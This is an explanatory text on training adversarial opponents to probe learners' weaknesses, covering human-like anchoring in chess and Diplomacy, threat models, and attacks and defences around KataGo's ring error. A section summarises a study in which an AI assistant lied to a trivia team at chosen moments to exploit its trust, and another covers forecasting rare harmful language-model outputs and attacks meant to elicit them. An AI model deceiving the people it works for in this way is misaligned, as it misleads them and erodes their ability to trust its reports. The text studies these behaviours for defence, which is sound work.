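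The learner also needs an *exit option* that ends the game at once without losing them rating points or money. If nobody uses it, everyone may be content, or people may be unable to find the button or afraid to press it. Having each learner press it once in a trial game ensures that they can find it. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, which describes an experiment with hidden actors at a staged social gathering, stresses that participants can withdraw even after the researchers reveal the deception. If a chess player withdraws at that point, the designer should also delete the games and any exploiter trained on them.

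Even a careful list of allowed tactics can leave out their combined effect. A learner might allow long games, complicated positions and fast replies, then discover after five hours that the combination is exhausting. It would help to limit total playing time, and to ask the learner again when the exploiter finds a tactic that the list doesn't clearly cover.

The debrief should come right after the match and show the learner which tactics the exploiter used, in which games, and which errors followed. To test whether the debrief worked, the designer can reuse the probe positions that detect taught habits. If a player's error rate on the queen-raid probes was 20% before the match, 40% after it and 35% after the debrief, the debrief reversed only a quarter of the increase. The designer should then offer practice against opponents who punish the raid.

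## Keeping the opponent's play close to human play

An exploiter could use only permitted tactics and still earn its reward with legal moves that no human opponent would choose. To discourage this, a designer can build an *anchor policy*, a model of human play, and reduce the exploiter's reward when its play departs from the model. Unlike the other tests, which sort errors that have already happened, an anchor changes which errors the exploiter looks for.

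### Errors minus a penalty

Let τ(a) be the probability, according to the anchor, that a human player would choose move a in the current position. Let π(a) be the probability that the exploiter chooses it, and v(a) the number of errors the exploiter can expect from the learner afterwards. The exploiter's goal is to maximise

Σ π(a) × v(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum after λ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the exploiter plays exactly as people do, and infinite if the exploiter ever plays a move that people never play. A larger λ penalizes departures from human play more heavily.

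To find the best policy, imagine shifting a little probability from one move to another. If that would raise the total, the exploiter should do it, so at the best policy every move must offer the same marginal gain. Adding probability to move a changes the total at the rate

v(a) − λ × log[π(a) / τ(a)] − λ

Setting this equal to one constant for all moves and solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(v(a) / λ) / Z

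where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each move's probability is therefore proportional to its anchor probability times exp(v(a) / λ).

Suppose people play a developing move 60% of the time, a pawn advance 39% of the time and an odd king walk 1% of the time. The moves have error values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. At λ = 0.2, the king walk gets a weight of 0.01 × exp(4.5) = 0.90. The three weights total 3.64, so the exploiter plays the king walk about 25% of the time.

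| | Developing move | Pawn advance | King walk | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.19 |
| λ = 0.5 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.23 |
| λ = 0.2 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0.39 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 0.83 |

The right λ depends on how the designer scores errors. If each error earned ten points instead of one, λ would have to be ten times as large to produce the same play, so it makes sense to train exploiters at several values and compare the errors they find. If an error appears even at a large λ, human-like play is enough to cause it, so the learner will probably make it in normal games too.

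The stress tests for aircraft warning systems used a related reward, which added the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. This reward omits the rest of the divergence, so an exploiter trained on it gains nothing by varying its moves. In the example at λ = 0.2, it would always choose the pawn advance, which has the highest value of v(a) + λ × log τ(a). The full penalty makes it mix its moves, as human opponents do.

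### Models of human chess

Maia is the obvious anchor for chess. The original version consists of nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that three of them predicted the exact human move 51% to 53% of the time at their own levels. Newer models have made anchors more flexible:

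- Maia-2, the model that Jiao and colleagues studied, takes the ratings of both players as input, in eleven bands, so a designer can set the exploiter's apparent strength and the learner's separately.
- Maia-3, which *Chessformer* (2026) introduced, learned from fast online games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Most such games are between middling players, so the researchers resampled them to give every skill level equal weight.
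- Maia4All, the subject of *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), imitates individuals by matching a new player to "prototype" players whose games it already knows well.
- *UniMaia* (2026) describes a model that changes its style of play in response to written prompts.

Maia4All would be useful to someone preparing for a particular rival. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia4All needs only about 20 of a person's games, whereas retraining the original Maia on one person took at least 5,000 and did not work with about 1,000. The prototypes still require around 2,500 games each, according to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026).

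An anchor needs accurate probabilities for every move, not just the most likely one, because the formula uses them all and errors on rare moves can matter a great deal. If the anchor put the king walk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the exploiter would play it about 3% of the time at λ = 0.2, not 25%. An anchor could make this mistake and still score well on predicting the most likely move. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* similarly criticises accuracy scores for missing the natural variability of human decisions. A designer should also check whether moves the anchor puts at 1% occur about 1% of the time.

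An anchor trained on many players can also lose some of their mistakes. Jacob's group notes that when the weakest Maia models mostly play their top choices, they seem to outperform the people they imitate, because individual players' odd mistakes average out. The strongest model, by contrast, plays below the level of its human counterparts in all but the fastest games, so an exploiter tied closely to it would be too weak for a learner rated 1900.

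### Combining the anchor with search

Jacob and colleagues tried to make these models stronger without making them less human. They let Maia search through 50 simulated continuations before each move, favoring moves it considered likely. The strength of this preference works much like λ. At the best setting, the 1900 model's accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, while a weaker preference lowered it to 52.4%. With some settings, Maia won more than 90% of games against the version without search and still predicted human moves better.

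So an anchor doesn't have to make an opponent weak, and some planning even makes it more human-like. However, these programs were trying to win, as people usually are. An exploiter looks for errors instead, and its search could lead it further from human play. The researchers also tested playing strength only against other programs.

Their larger experiment used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Each turn, the players secretly write orders for all their units, then carry them out simultaneously. One player's units can support another's, so success depends on cooperating with rivals. The researchers used the "no-press" variant, which doesn't allow players to talk.

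Their method, piKL-Hedge, subtracts λ times the divergence from a player's expected result. The anchor is a network that imitates human Diplomacy players. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and plays that turn against itself many times. It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned. After t rounds, with a learning rate η, it chooses each option with probability proportional to

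exp{[η × total value + t × λ × η × log τ(a)] / [1 + t × λ × η]}

As t grows, this approaches τ(a) × exp(average value / λ), the same result as in the chess example. The program needs the repeated rounds because each player's best orders depend on what the others do.

Jacob's group also proved that, after many rounds, the average policy's divergence from the anchor is at most D / λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's possible reward. Doubling λ halves this limit. The limit can be very loose. In the three-move example with λ = 0.5, setting D to 0.9 gives a limit of 1.8, but the actual divergence is about 0.05.

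The researchers measured how well the program predicted human orders in 226 games and how it scored in 700 games against six copies of the imitation network. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the network did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, the λ = 0.001 version had the highest average score, 32.9%. The best program without an anchor averaged 31.3%, but each score had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Meta's later Diplomacy programs, Diplodocus and Cicero, built on the same method.

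### What happens without an anchor

Diplomacy also shows how far training can drift from human play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. A program based on human data did extremely badly when it played against six copies of DORA. But a single copy of DORA playing against six of the human-based programs also did worse than they did. DORA had learned a style that worked well among copies of itself but not among opponents that played more like people.

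A chess exploiter has no allies, so it can't fail in quite this way. Still, a learner trained against something like DORA would learn to handle habits its usual opponents don't have.

Starting from human play is not enough to prevent the drift. Jacob and colleagues tested DORA and a related program that had first imitated people and then improved by playing against itself. DORA predicted 29.1% of human orders and the other program 37.8%, which the researchers considered poor. AlphaStar's developers reset their exploiters to an imitation of human play and, according to Jacob and colleagues, also penalised departures from it during training. With the reset alone, each exploiter could have drifted until the next reset.

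If an artificial learner has no human opponents to imitate, the anchor can be a group of other programs. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) studied two programs that controlled different parts of one simulated robot and tried to move it in opposite directions. Shen and How trained a model of the opponent to resemble its observed play, to perform well and to stay close to a set of five other trained opponents. They measured closeness with a classifier trained to tell the model's behaviour from that of the set. They wanted to stop the learner from adapting too narrowly to one opponent, but the same classifier could be used to penalise an exploiter for departing from the set's behaviour.

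### Choosing among human-like moves

In a simpler design, a human-imitation model proposes the moves and the exploiter chooses among them. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues built exploiters of this kind to measure the weaknesses of their own programs (*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, 2020). They wanted a test that needed little information about the target because people can exploit Diplomacy programs after only a few games.

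On each turn, the exploiter works as follows:

1. It samples one, two or four sets of orders that its six opponents, all copies of the target, might give.
2. It samples 64 possible sets of orders for itself at each of four *temperatures*, settings that control how often unlikely options appear.
3. It tries each of its own options against the same sampled opponents and uses a value network to estimate how good the resulting position would be.
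4. It plays the option with the highest average.

In the restricted version, all the exploiter's options came from the human-imitation network, and the value network came from a separate training run. A less restricted version also took options from the target itself and used the target's own value network. These are the margins by which the exploiters beat the program that had done best in the researchers' direct comparisons:

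| Samples of the opponents' orders | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like options only | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Human-like options and the target's own | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The human-like exploiter found real weaknesses, but it was slow and missed much of what the stronger exploiter could exploit. The stronger exploiter also had a value network that suited its target better, so human-like play doesn't explain the whole gap. Both exploiters looked only one turn ahead, so Anthony and colleagues treat the results as lower bounds.

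Training with human-like options also improved the programs. The best of them learned from options that came partly from the human-imitation network. Against an older program that imitates people, variants trained with this mixture averaged 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for variants trained without the human-like options.

Unlike the penalty, this filter does not discourage rare moves once the imitation model has proposed them. In the chess example, 64 samples at the ordinary temperature would include the king walk 47% of the time, and the exploiter would then always play it because it has the highest error value. With more samples, rare moves would appear even more often. A designer who uses a filter should therefore set a minimum probability for each move, or add the penalty as well.

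### Players who trained with chess computers

People also seem to learn different things from opponents that don't play like people. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied what happened when chess computers first went on sale. Western European players could buy them from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union had almost no access until after 1989. They compared how the two groups' tournament results changed, using records from 1970 to 2000.

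Access to computers improved results overall, but players with access gained less from their opponents' blunders. In 93,306 records of games between Western and Soviet players, an opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access and 29.6 points for players with it. The researchers attribute this difference to players with access having less practice at spotting and punishing human mistakes, because computers don't lose concentration as people do. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* reports the same conclusion from the published version of the study, which used a smaller sample.

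The difference of 2.8 points is small, with a standard error of 1.3. It may simply be due to players with access already winning more often than players without it when their opponents did not blunder, so a blunder could improve their chances less. In games with a blunder, they were still about 5 points more likely to win.

The study also measured whether players could get a computer, not whether they trained with one. A 1987 market survey that Gaessler and Piezunka reproduce estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one. The share may have been much higher among serious tournament players, but some players in the "access" group surely never used a computer.

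An anchored exploiter will make some human mistakes of its own, and the learner can practise punishing them. If the explanation is right, this practice is an advantage that an error count doesn't measure. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that training programs might work better if they occasionally blundered like people.

### Small departures add up

A small penalty on each move can still allow a lot of steering over a whole game. For example, the rook ending arises in 4% of normal games, and the learner misplays it 30% of the time. If the exploiter can fully control whether the ending arises, and nothing else about the game affects the error count, then at λ = 0.1 games with the ending get a weight of 0.04 × exp(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.80, compared with 0.96 for all other games. The exploiter will therefore reach the ending in about 46% of games.

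The total divergence for such a game is only about 0.8. Spread over 40 moves, that is 0.02 per move, the same as choosing one of two equally popular moves 60% of the time instead of 50%, so no single move would look unusual.

Steering like this may be just what a coach wants, but equally small departures from human play can also manufacture mistakes. Suppose an early queen raid succeeds against human opponents 30% of the time, and the exploiter lets it succeed 60% of the time to encourage the habit. The divergence is about 0.19 per game. At λ = 0.1, the total penalty over thirty such games is less than 0.6 points, and the exploiter gains more than that from a single later error.

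The designer can catch both patterns by comparing whole games as well as single moves. If the ending arises eleven times as often as it does between people, or the raid succeeds twice as often, the total departure from human play is obvious. Limiting these frequencies would restrict the exploiter more directly than a larger λ, which would also discourage harmless variety within each game.

### Human play includes bad behaviour

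An anchor makes an exploiter human-like, but people also bluff, stall and try to annoy each other. If human players often set a certain dishonest trap, the anchor will give it a high probability, and the exploiter will be penalized very little for using it. Anthony and colleagues warn that programs for the version of Diplomacy that allows conversation might learn to build trust and then exploit it. A better model of human negotiators would not remove this risk, because deals and betrayals are part of how people play.

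Imitation can also copy behaviour that nobody intended as play. Some people in the Diplomacy records had abandoned their games, so their units stayed in place turn after turn. Anthony's group found that one of their imitation networks also left its units in place, and sometimes failed to beat even an opponent that moved at random. A chess anchor could similarly learn from players who lost on purpose to lower their rating. The designer has to remove such games before training the anchor, and use a separate list of forbidden tactics to exclude common but unwelcome human behaviour.

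Most anchors also cover only the choice of move. A model that takes only the board as input does not penalize a chess exploiter for answering instantly or sending insults. The designer could extend the anchor to thinking time by using a model that predicts how long a person will think, such as Allie, a chess model mentioned in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. The anchor would then penalize an exploiter for replying instantly in positions where most people take twenty seconds.

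### Whose play counts as human?

An anchor may match human players well on average without resembling any of the learner's opponents. Maia-3 was trained on fast online games, but someone who plays slow games at a local club will meet different openings and more careful defence. If three of the club's ten regular players like an opening that hardly anyone uses online, the anchor will make the exploiter less likely to play it, even though the learner needs to practise against it.

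How well a model fits human play can also vary within a game. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* compared Maia-3 with a model that knows the players' clock times, on 1.49 million positions. The clock-aware model's accuracy was 1.34 percentage points higher overall and 4.92 points higher when players were in severe time trouble. Scrambling the clock information removed most of the 4.92-point gap. Maia-3's training left out most hurried moves, so it is least reliable as an anchor in time trouble, when many games are decided.

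A designer can test an anchor by checking how well it predicts the moves of the learner's actual opponents. If it predicts them poorly, *Maia4All* could model several of those opponents from a few dozen games each, and the designer could average the models' move probabilities. This would restore the club's favourite opening. But an anchor built from three or four people would also reproduce their personal habits, which the learner's next opponent may not share.

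### Real flaws that the penalty hides

The penalty discourages the exploiter from searching where people rarely play, even if the learner has a serious weakness there. The ring attack on KataGo exploits such a weakness. A designer could use a model of human Go players as the anchor, and KataGo already has one that imitates players of different strengths and historical periods, according to *Matilda*. Suppose the attack takes 50 moves and the model gives each a 10% chance. An exploiter that plays them all with certainty has a total divergence of about 115 from the model. If winning the game is worth one point, λ would have to be below 0.009 for the reward to exceed the penalty.

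At such a low λ, the penalty hardly restricts anything else. In the three-move example, the exploiter would play the king walk practically every time. So no single λ can both allow the ring attack and keep the exploiter's ordinary play human-like. Training could fail even at a low λ, because an exploiter that starts with human-like moves may never complete a ring and learn that it works.

When an anchored exploiter finds no weakness, the designer has learned only that human-like play did not reveal one at that λ. A second exploiter without an anchor could search for weaknesses the first one missed, which matters most if the learner will face people who deliberately look for unusual attacks.

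## When the learner will face real attackers

Some learners will face opponents who look for their mistakes. A Go program on a public server may face people who have studied the ring attack, and a program that approves payments will face thieves. The tests described so far give less weight to an error if it is rare in normal play or if the opponent caused it, but both adjustments can be wrong for these learners.

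An attacker gains as much from a manufactured mistake as from an exposed weakness. If a thief rushes a payment program into sending money, the owner loses the money even if the program never makes that mistake at its usual pace. A mistake's rarity offers little protection, because an attacker can steer towards the rare case. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary cases wrong. Asking what is normal may not help, because normal play includes the games a learner is preparing for, and if those games include attacks, the attackers' tactics are normal too.

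Whether an attacker exposes a weakness or manufactures a mistake has little bearing on how much the attack could cost, but knowing which it is helps the owner decide what to change. If the payment program also approves the thief's request at its usual pace, it needs better judgment about payments. If it makes the mistake only when rushed, a compulsory delay may be enough.

### One rare flaw and five attackers

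Suppose a game program has a flaw that appears once in 10 million ordinary games. In a million ordinary games, the expected number of failures is 0.1. Then five people learn how to trigger the flaw. Each plays 100 games and succeeds in 90% of them:

5 × 100 × 0.9 = 450 failures

The attackers play only 500 games but cause 450 failures, 4,500 times the 0.1 expected from a million ordinary games. Even if such a group has only a 1% chance of appearing, the expected number of failures from attackers is 4.5. Ordinary games would be the larger expected source of failures only if that chance were below 1 in 4,500.

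Even so, the flaw isn't necessarily the first thing to repair. A learner that makes the rook-ending error in 1.2% of its normal games would make it 12,000 times in a million games. Unless each attack does at least 27 times as much damage as a misplayed rook ending, the ordinary weakness does more damage overall.

### What would an attacker need?

If attackers matter, a designer can ask whether someone could cause this error once the learner is in use, and what access, knowledge and money they would need. These questions are more useful than "is this normal?" Gilmer and colleagues recommend asking about the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and available actions, and whether the attacker or defender moves first. Security researchers call the answers a *threat model*. Without one, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a claim that a system resists attack is often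 either impossible or trivially easy to disprove.

The same questions separate errors that looked alike in the exploiter's score:

| Error | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplayed rook ending | One game | The learner's past games | One game |
| KataGo's ring error | One game | The ring attack, which is public | One long game |
| Mistake caused by a false entry in an agent's notes | A way to change the notes | How the agent uses them | Depends on the notes' security |
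| Bad habit taught over thirty games | Thirty games against a learner that is still learning | How the learner responds to wins and losses | Thirty games, many of them lost |

The third error matters little if nobody outside the company can change the agent's notes, no matter how often an exploiter with that access produced it. An attacker cannot cause the fourth in a program that never updates and keeps no memory between games.

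A possible attack may still be a poor choice for the attacker. Researchers often justified work on subtle image changes by imagining someone who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Similarly, someone who only wants to beat a club player at online chess can secretly use an engine, and has little reason to spend months training an exploiter.

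The cost of finding an attack can also differ greatly from the cost of using it. Suppose it takes $50,000 of computing to find a flaw in a payment program. Each attempt to exploit the flaw costs $20, and 90% of attempts succeed, bringing in $200 each. The average profit per attempt is 0.9 × $200 − $20 = $160, so the attacker breaks even after 313 attempts. If someone publishes the method, the next attacker saves the $50,000 and profits almost immediately. The designer therefore has to repeat the assessment when an attack becomes public.

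The exploiter should have roughly the same access as real attackers. KataGo's attackers could run its network as often as they liked, because anyone can download it. An attacker facing a private program might see only its moves. If the designer gives the exploiter extra access, the exploiter's success rate is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how often real attackers will succeed.

An attacker with more freedom should never be weaker than a more restricted one, since it can copy whatever the restricted one does. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result *hardness inversion* and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. Suppose an exploiter with a penalty for departing from human play beats a learner in 30% of games, while one without the penalty wins 10%. The second exploiter has probably searched badly, so its 10% win rate is weak evidence that the learner is safe. Such mistakes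 are common. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences against altered inputs that later work found weaker than first reported.

### Three defences for Go programs

Go is a good game for studying repairs because the main weakness is well understood. People can learn to recognise and avoid KataGo's ring error, so a superhuman program should be able to do the same. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training new attackers against each. They wanted a program that would not make losing mistakes a human would avoid, would take a lot of compute to attack, and would overcome its weaknesses given more time to search.

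| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | Result against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-built positions | Never lost to the original ring attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 visits to one attacker and 65% at 4,096 visits to another |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | Beat nearly all earlier attackers' attempts | Lost 81% of games at 512 visits to one attacker and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
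| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits | Lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developers had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But an attacker trained further against the defended program won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

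The December 2023 version had more than twice as much of this practice, and a new ring attacker still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that more search reduced the attacker's win rate to 27% at 65,536 visits. The developers added positions from the new attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The attackers differed, so these win rates don't show whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat.

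One attacker found a different kind of flaw in the December 2023 version. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo then had to take a stone back to avoid a heavy loss, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received information about which moves the rule forbade. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

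For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits per move, but rarely reached 100%. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions then beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo had 4,096 visits, whereas the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

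Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Gilmer and colleagues had explained that a defender who moves second has this advantage because a fixed attack produces a predictable set of situations to train on. But a real attacker can wait for the repair and then look for a way around it.

The third defence tested whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It still lost most of its games to a ring attacker that had received extra training. They suspect that practising against an identical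 opponent may be the problem, because neither side has much reason to try such strange positions.

The ring error is still an exposed weakness. More practice was a sensible way to fix it, but KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle. Human players find the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to handle.

### Later Go networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from a million games by strong human players. Each network then played the original ring attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of the games and against the mixed network in 24%.

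That is a large improvement against a fixed attacker, but the ring attack had also failed against the defended versions of KataGo until someone trained it further. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. In 2026, the KataGo project released a strong transformer network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but gives no results against trained attackers. Better play in ordinary fights is weak evidence of resistance to attack, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the ring attack.

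### An assistant that began to mislead its team

An attacker can also pose as a helper. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three university students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered separately, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided a set of influence points among the three players and the assistant. The team scored the points given to whoever had answered correctly, so it did best when it trusted the right members. Everyone learned the correct answer afterwards.

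For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and did not try to mislead anyone. In the other fifteen rounds, it chose when to lie by predicting how its answers would affect the team's trust. When it lied, it agreed with the most accurate player so far, if that player was wrong. For twelve teams, the assistant predicted trust with a formula adapted from psychology, and for thirteen, it used a small neural network fitted to data on how people had assigned their points.

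The teams' average scores fell below their own earlier level with both assistants. The drop was statistically significant for the neural network (p < 0.01) but not for the formula (p = 0.12), and the neural network lowered scores significantly more than the formula did. The students gave the assistant fewer points as it made more mistakes, but according to Musaffar and colleagues, this distrust came too late to prevent the harm. The teams also failed to learn which of their own members to trust.

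No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a change in the questions could explain part of the drop. The experiment also didn't include an assistant that lied equally often but at random, so it's hard to say how much the timing mattered. The researchers fixed the honest period in advance as a baseline, so the experiment doesn't show an AI system deciding to build trust in order to exploit it later.

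The extra errors are manufactured, because the assistant supplied false information and exploited the team's trust. Whether they matter outside the laboratory depends on whether an attacker could control the assistant, see everyone's answers first and know which were right. Musaffar and colleagues think these requirements make their attack largely ineffective in the real world. But a team that doesn't get quick feedback might take longer to notice that its assistant had become unreliable.

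The diagnosis suggests keeping a running record of how often each member has been right, rather than more trivia practice. Such a record might help teams notice both the assistant's decline and their own best player. Replacing the students with language models would not have solved the problem. Musaffar and colleagues gave several models the teams' records and chat logs and asked them to assign the points, and every model scored significantly worse in the rounds with lies.

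### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models have to weigh failures that turn up in ordinary use against those that only a determined search can find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* offers a way to estimate the first kind before release. Its forecasts use an approximate formula for p, the highest probability of a certain harmful response among n prompts:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

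where C and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous test prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 10,000. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 has reduced the exponent of ten from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts would fail about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

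Tests of the method on Claude models from 2024 used requests for dangerous information. Forecasts made from 900 prompts predicted the worst result among 90,000 to within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Small probabilities can also add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

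The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same mixture as the test prompts. Attackers can break this assumption by adjusting their prompts to the model's answers, so a forecast may understate the danger they pose. According to the paper, a deliberate search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place, so its results may poorly represent ordinary use.

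An evaluator can use the forecast for ordinary users and apply the threat-model test to each failure a search finds. If an outsider could easily cause the failure through the public service, its rarity in ordinary use is no reason to dismiss it. If the failure requires access that no outsider has, the evaluator can give it a lower priority, though it might still matter if an employee or someone with a stolen copy of the model could cause it.

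Some developers concentrate on failures that people could cause with readable text. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one language model to resist attacks from another, then tested it against attackers that could adapt to it. The trained model resisted them better than the comparison models did, especially when the attacks were human-readable, the kind the defence was mainly meant to stop. Readable attacks are easier for people to share, but focusing on them is a choice about which attackers to prepare for. It has the same drawback as a human-likeness penalty, because an attacker who doesn't need readable text can look for unreadable attacks instead.

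### Which repair follows?

The earlier tests can now help the designer decide what to fix, even when every error on the list is one that attackers could exploit:

| What the tests found | First repair to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A rested learner also errs in the position | Practice on that position and variations of it | It learns the examples but not the principle |
| The learner errs only under pressure | Practice under pressure, or a way to relieve it | The attacker finds another kind of pressure |
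| The error appears only after many games with the exploiter | Protect how the learner learns | It misses useful lessons too |
| The error depends on a tactic that nobody needs | Forbid the tactic | The attacker finds a way around the rule |

Practice can work well on a narrow problem. KataGo's developers used hand-built positions to fix its play in a notoriously complicated opening. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness seemed to reappear when a transformer program, which Tseng and colleagues had trained without those positions, played the professional Ryan Li. A ring can take many more forms than a standard opening, so the designer should leave some variations out of practice and check that the learner can handle them.

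*Resistance to pressure* depends partly on skill and partly on design. A chess player's only option is to practise playing with little time left, but the payment program's owner can remove the pressure by delaying every large payment by an hour.

*Protected learning* limits what a stranger can teach the learner. An agent could keep notes from each new opponent separate until results against others confirm them, and its owner could keep a frozen copy to restore. But learning quickly can also be a defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that update while an attacker is still looking for a flaw, so that an attack stops working soon after its first success. A program that updates so readily would also be easier for an opponent to steer deliberately. It might be safer for the program to start avoiding a losing line immediately but adopt a new winning line only after testing it against other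 opponents.

A rule against the tactic works best when software can enforce it. One example is the patch against KataGo's early passing, which *Adversarial policies in Go* calls a "hardcoded defense". No similar rule could stop the ring attack, because it doesn't depend on any single move that KataGo could be forbidden to make. A chess site can block messages during games, but a written ban on insults will not deter an attacker who is willing to lose their account.

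Any of these repairs can make ordinary play worse. Suppose a repair cuts the five attackers' success rate from 90% to 20% but adds one failure per 1,000 ordinary games. Attacks make up 0.05% of games here, so in a million games the repair prevents 350 failures and causes about 1,000. If all failures are equally bad, the repair is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 0.14% of games. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

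A designer who doesn't know how common attacks will be can calculate the break-even point and ask whether it seems plausible. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. Attackers can also exploit ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker tries ordinary, unaltered cases until one fails.

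After a repair, the designer should train a new exploiter against the repaired learner, with at least as much computing as the first one had. The Go results show that the old exploiter's failure is not enough evidence that the repair worked. If the new exploiter needs ten times as much computing to succeed, the repair is useful even though the flaw remains. In the payment example, a tenfold increase would raise the cost of finding the attack from $50,000 to $500,000 and the break-even point from 313 attempts to 3,125. The owner might notice the thefts before the attacker breaks even.

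## Combining the tests in a training reward

No single test is enough to set an exploiter's reward. A learner that has been taught a bad habit will repeat it against every opponent on the panel, so an exploiter rewarded only for recurrence would get credit for the habit. If the reward depended only on normal play, the exploiter would get no credit for the ring attack on KataGo. A designer can combine the tests, but has to choose how much weight to give each one.

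The training cycle and reward below are an illustration, not a validated method. All the weights are invented.

### One training cycle

Suppose an exploiter plays thirty practice games against an artificial chess learner.

1. **Play.** The designer saves a frozen copy of the learner, including its memory, and the match begins. Software records every position, clock reading and message.
2. **Flag errors.** An engine marks each learner move that loses at least 10 percentage points of winning chances.
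3. **Reject forbidden tactics.** The designer compares the games with the list of permitted tactics. Errors that follow a breach in the same game earn nothing.
4. **Replay from a neutral state.** The learner, as it was at that moment, plays each flagged position 20 times under the recorded conditions. The frozen copy plays it 20 times with its usual time and no messages.
5. **Try the panel.** Panel members take over the exploiter's side ten moves before the error (or at the start of the game) and play 20 games against the frozen copy.
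6. **Compare a stronger player.** A reference player rated a few hundred points higher plays the flagged position 20 times.
7. **Probe for changed habits.** The trained learner takes a set of probe positions, and so does a control copy that has played thirty games against ordinary opponents.
8. **Pay.** The exploiter receives its reward and updates its play.

The exploiter receives no reward signal until step 8. Rewarding it at step 2 and correcting the reward later would create an incentive to collect as many errors as possible before the corrections arrived.

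### Gates and weights

A *gate* is a yes-or-no condition that cancels the pay for an error, while a *weight* raises or lowers it. Researchers who train language models to write hard problems already combine the two. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one model to set problems that another model would fail to solve. The setter's reward is

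reward = (1 if the problem is valid, otherwise 0) × (1 − the solver's success rate)

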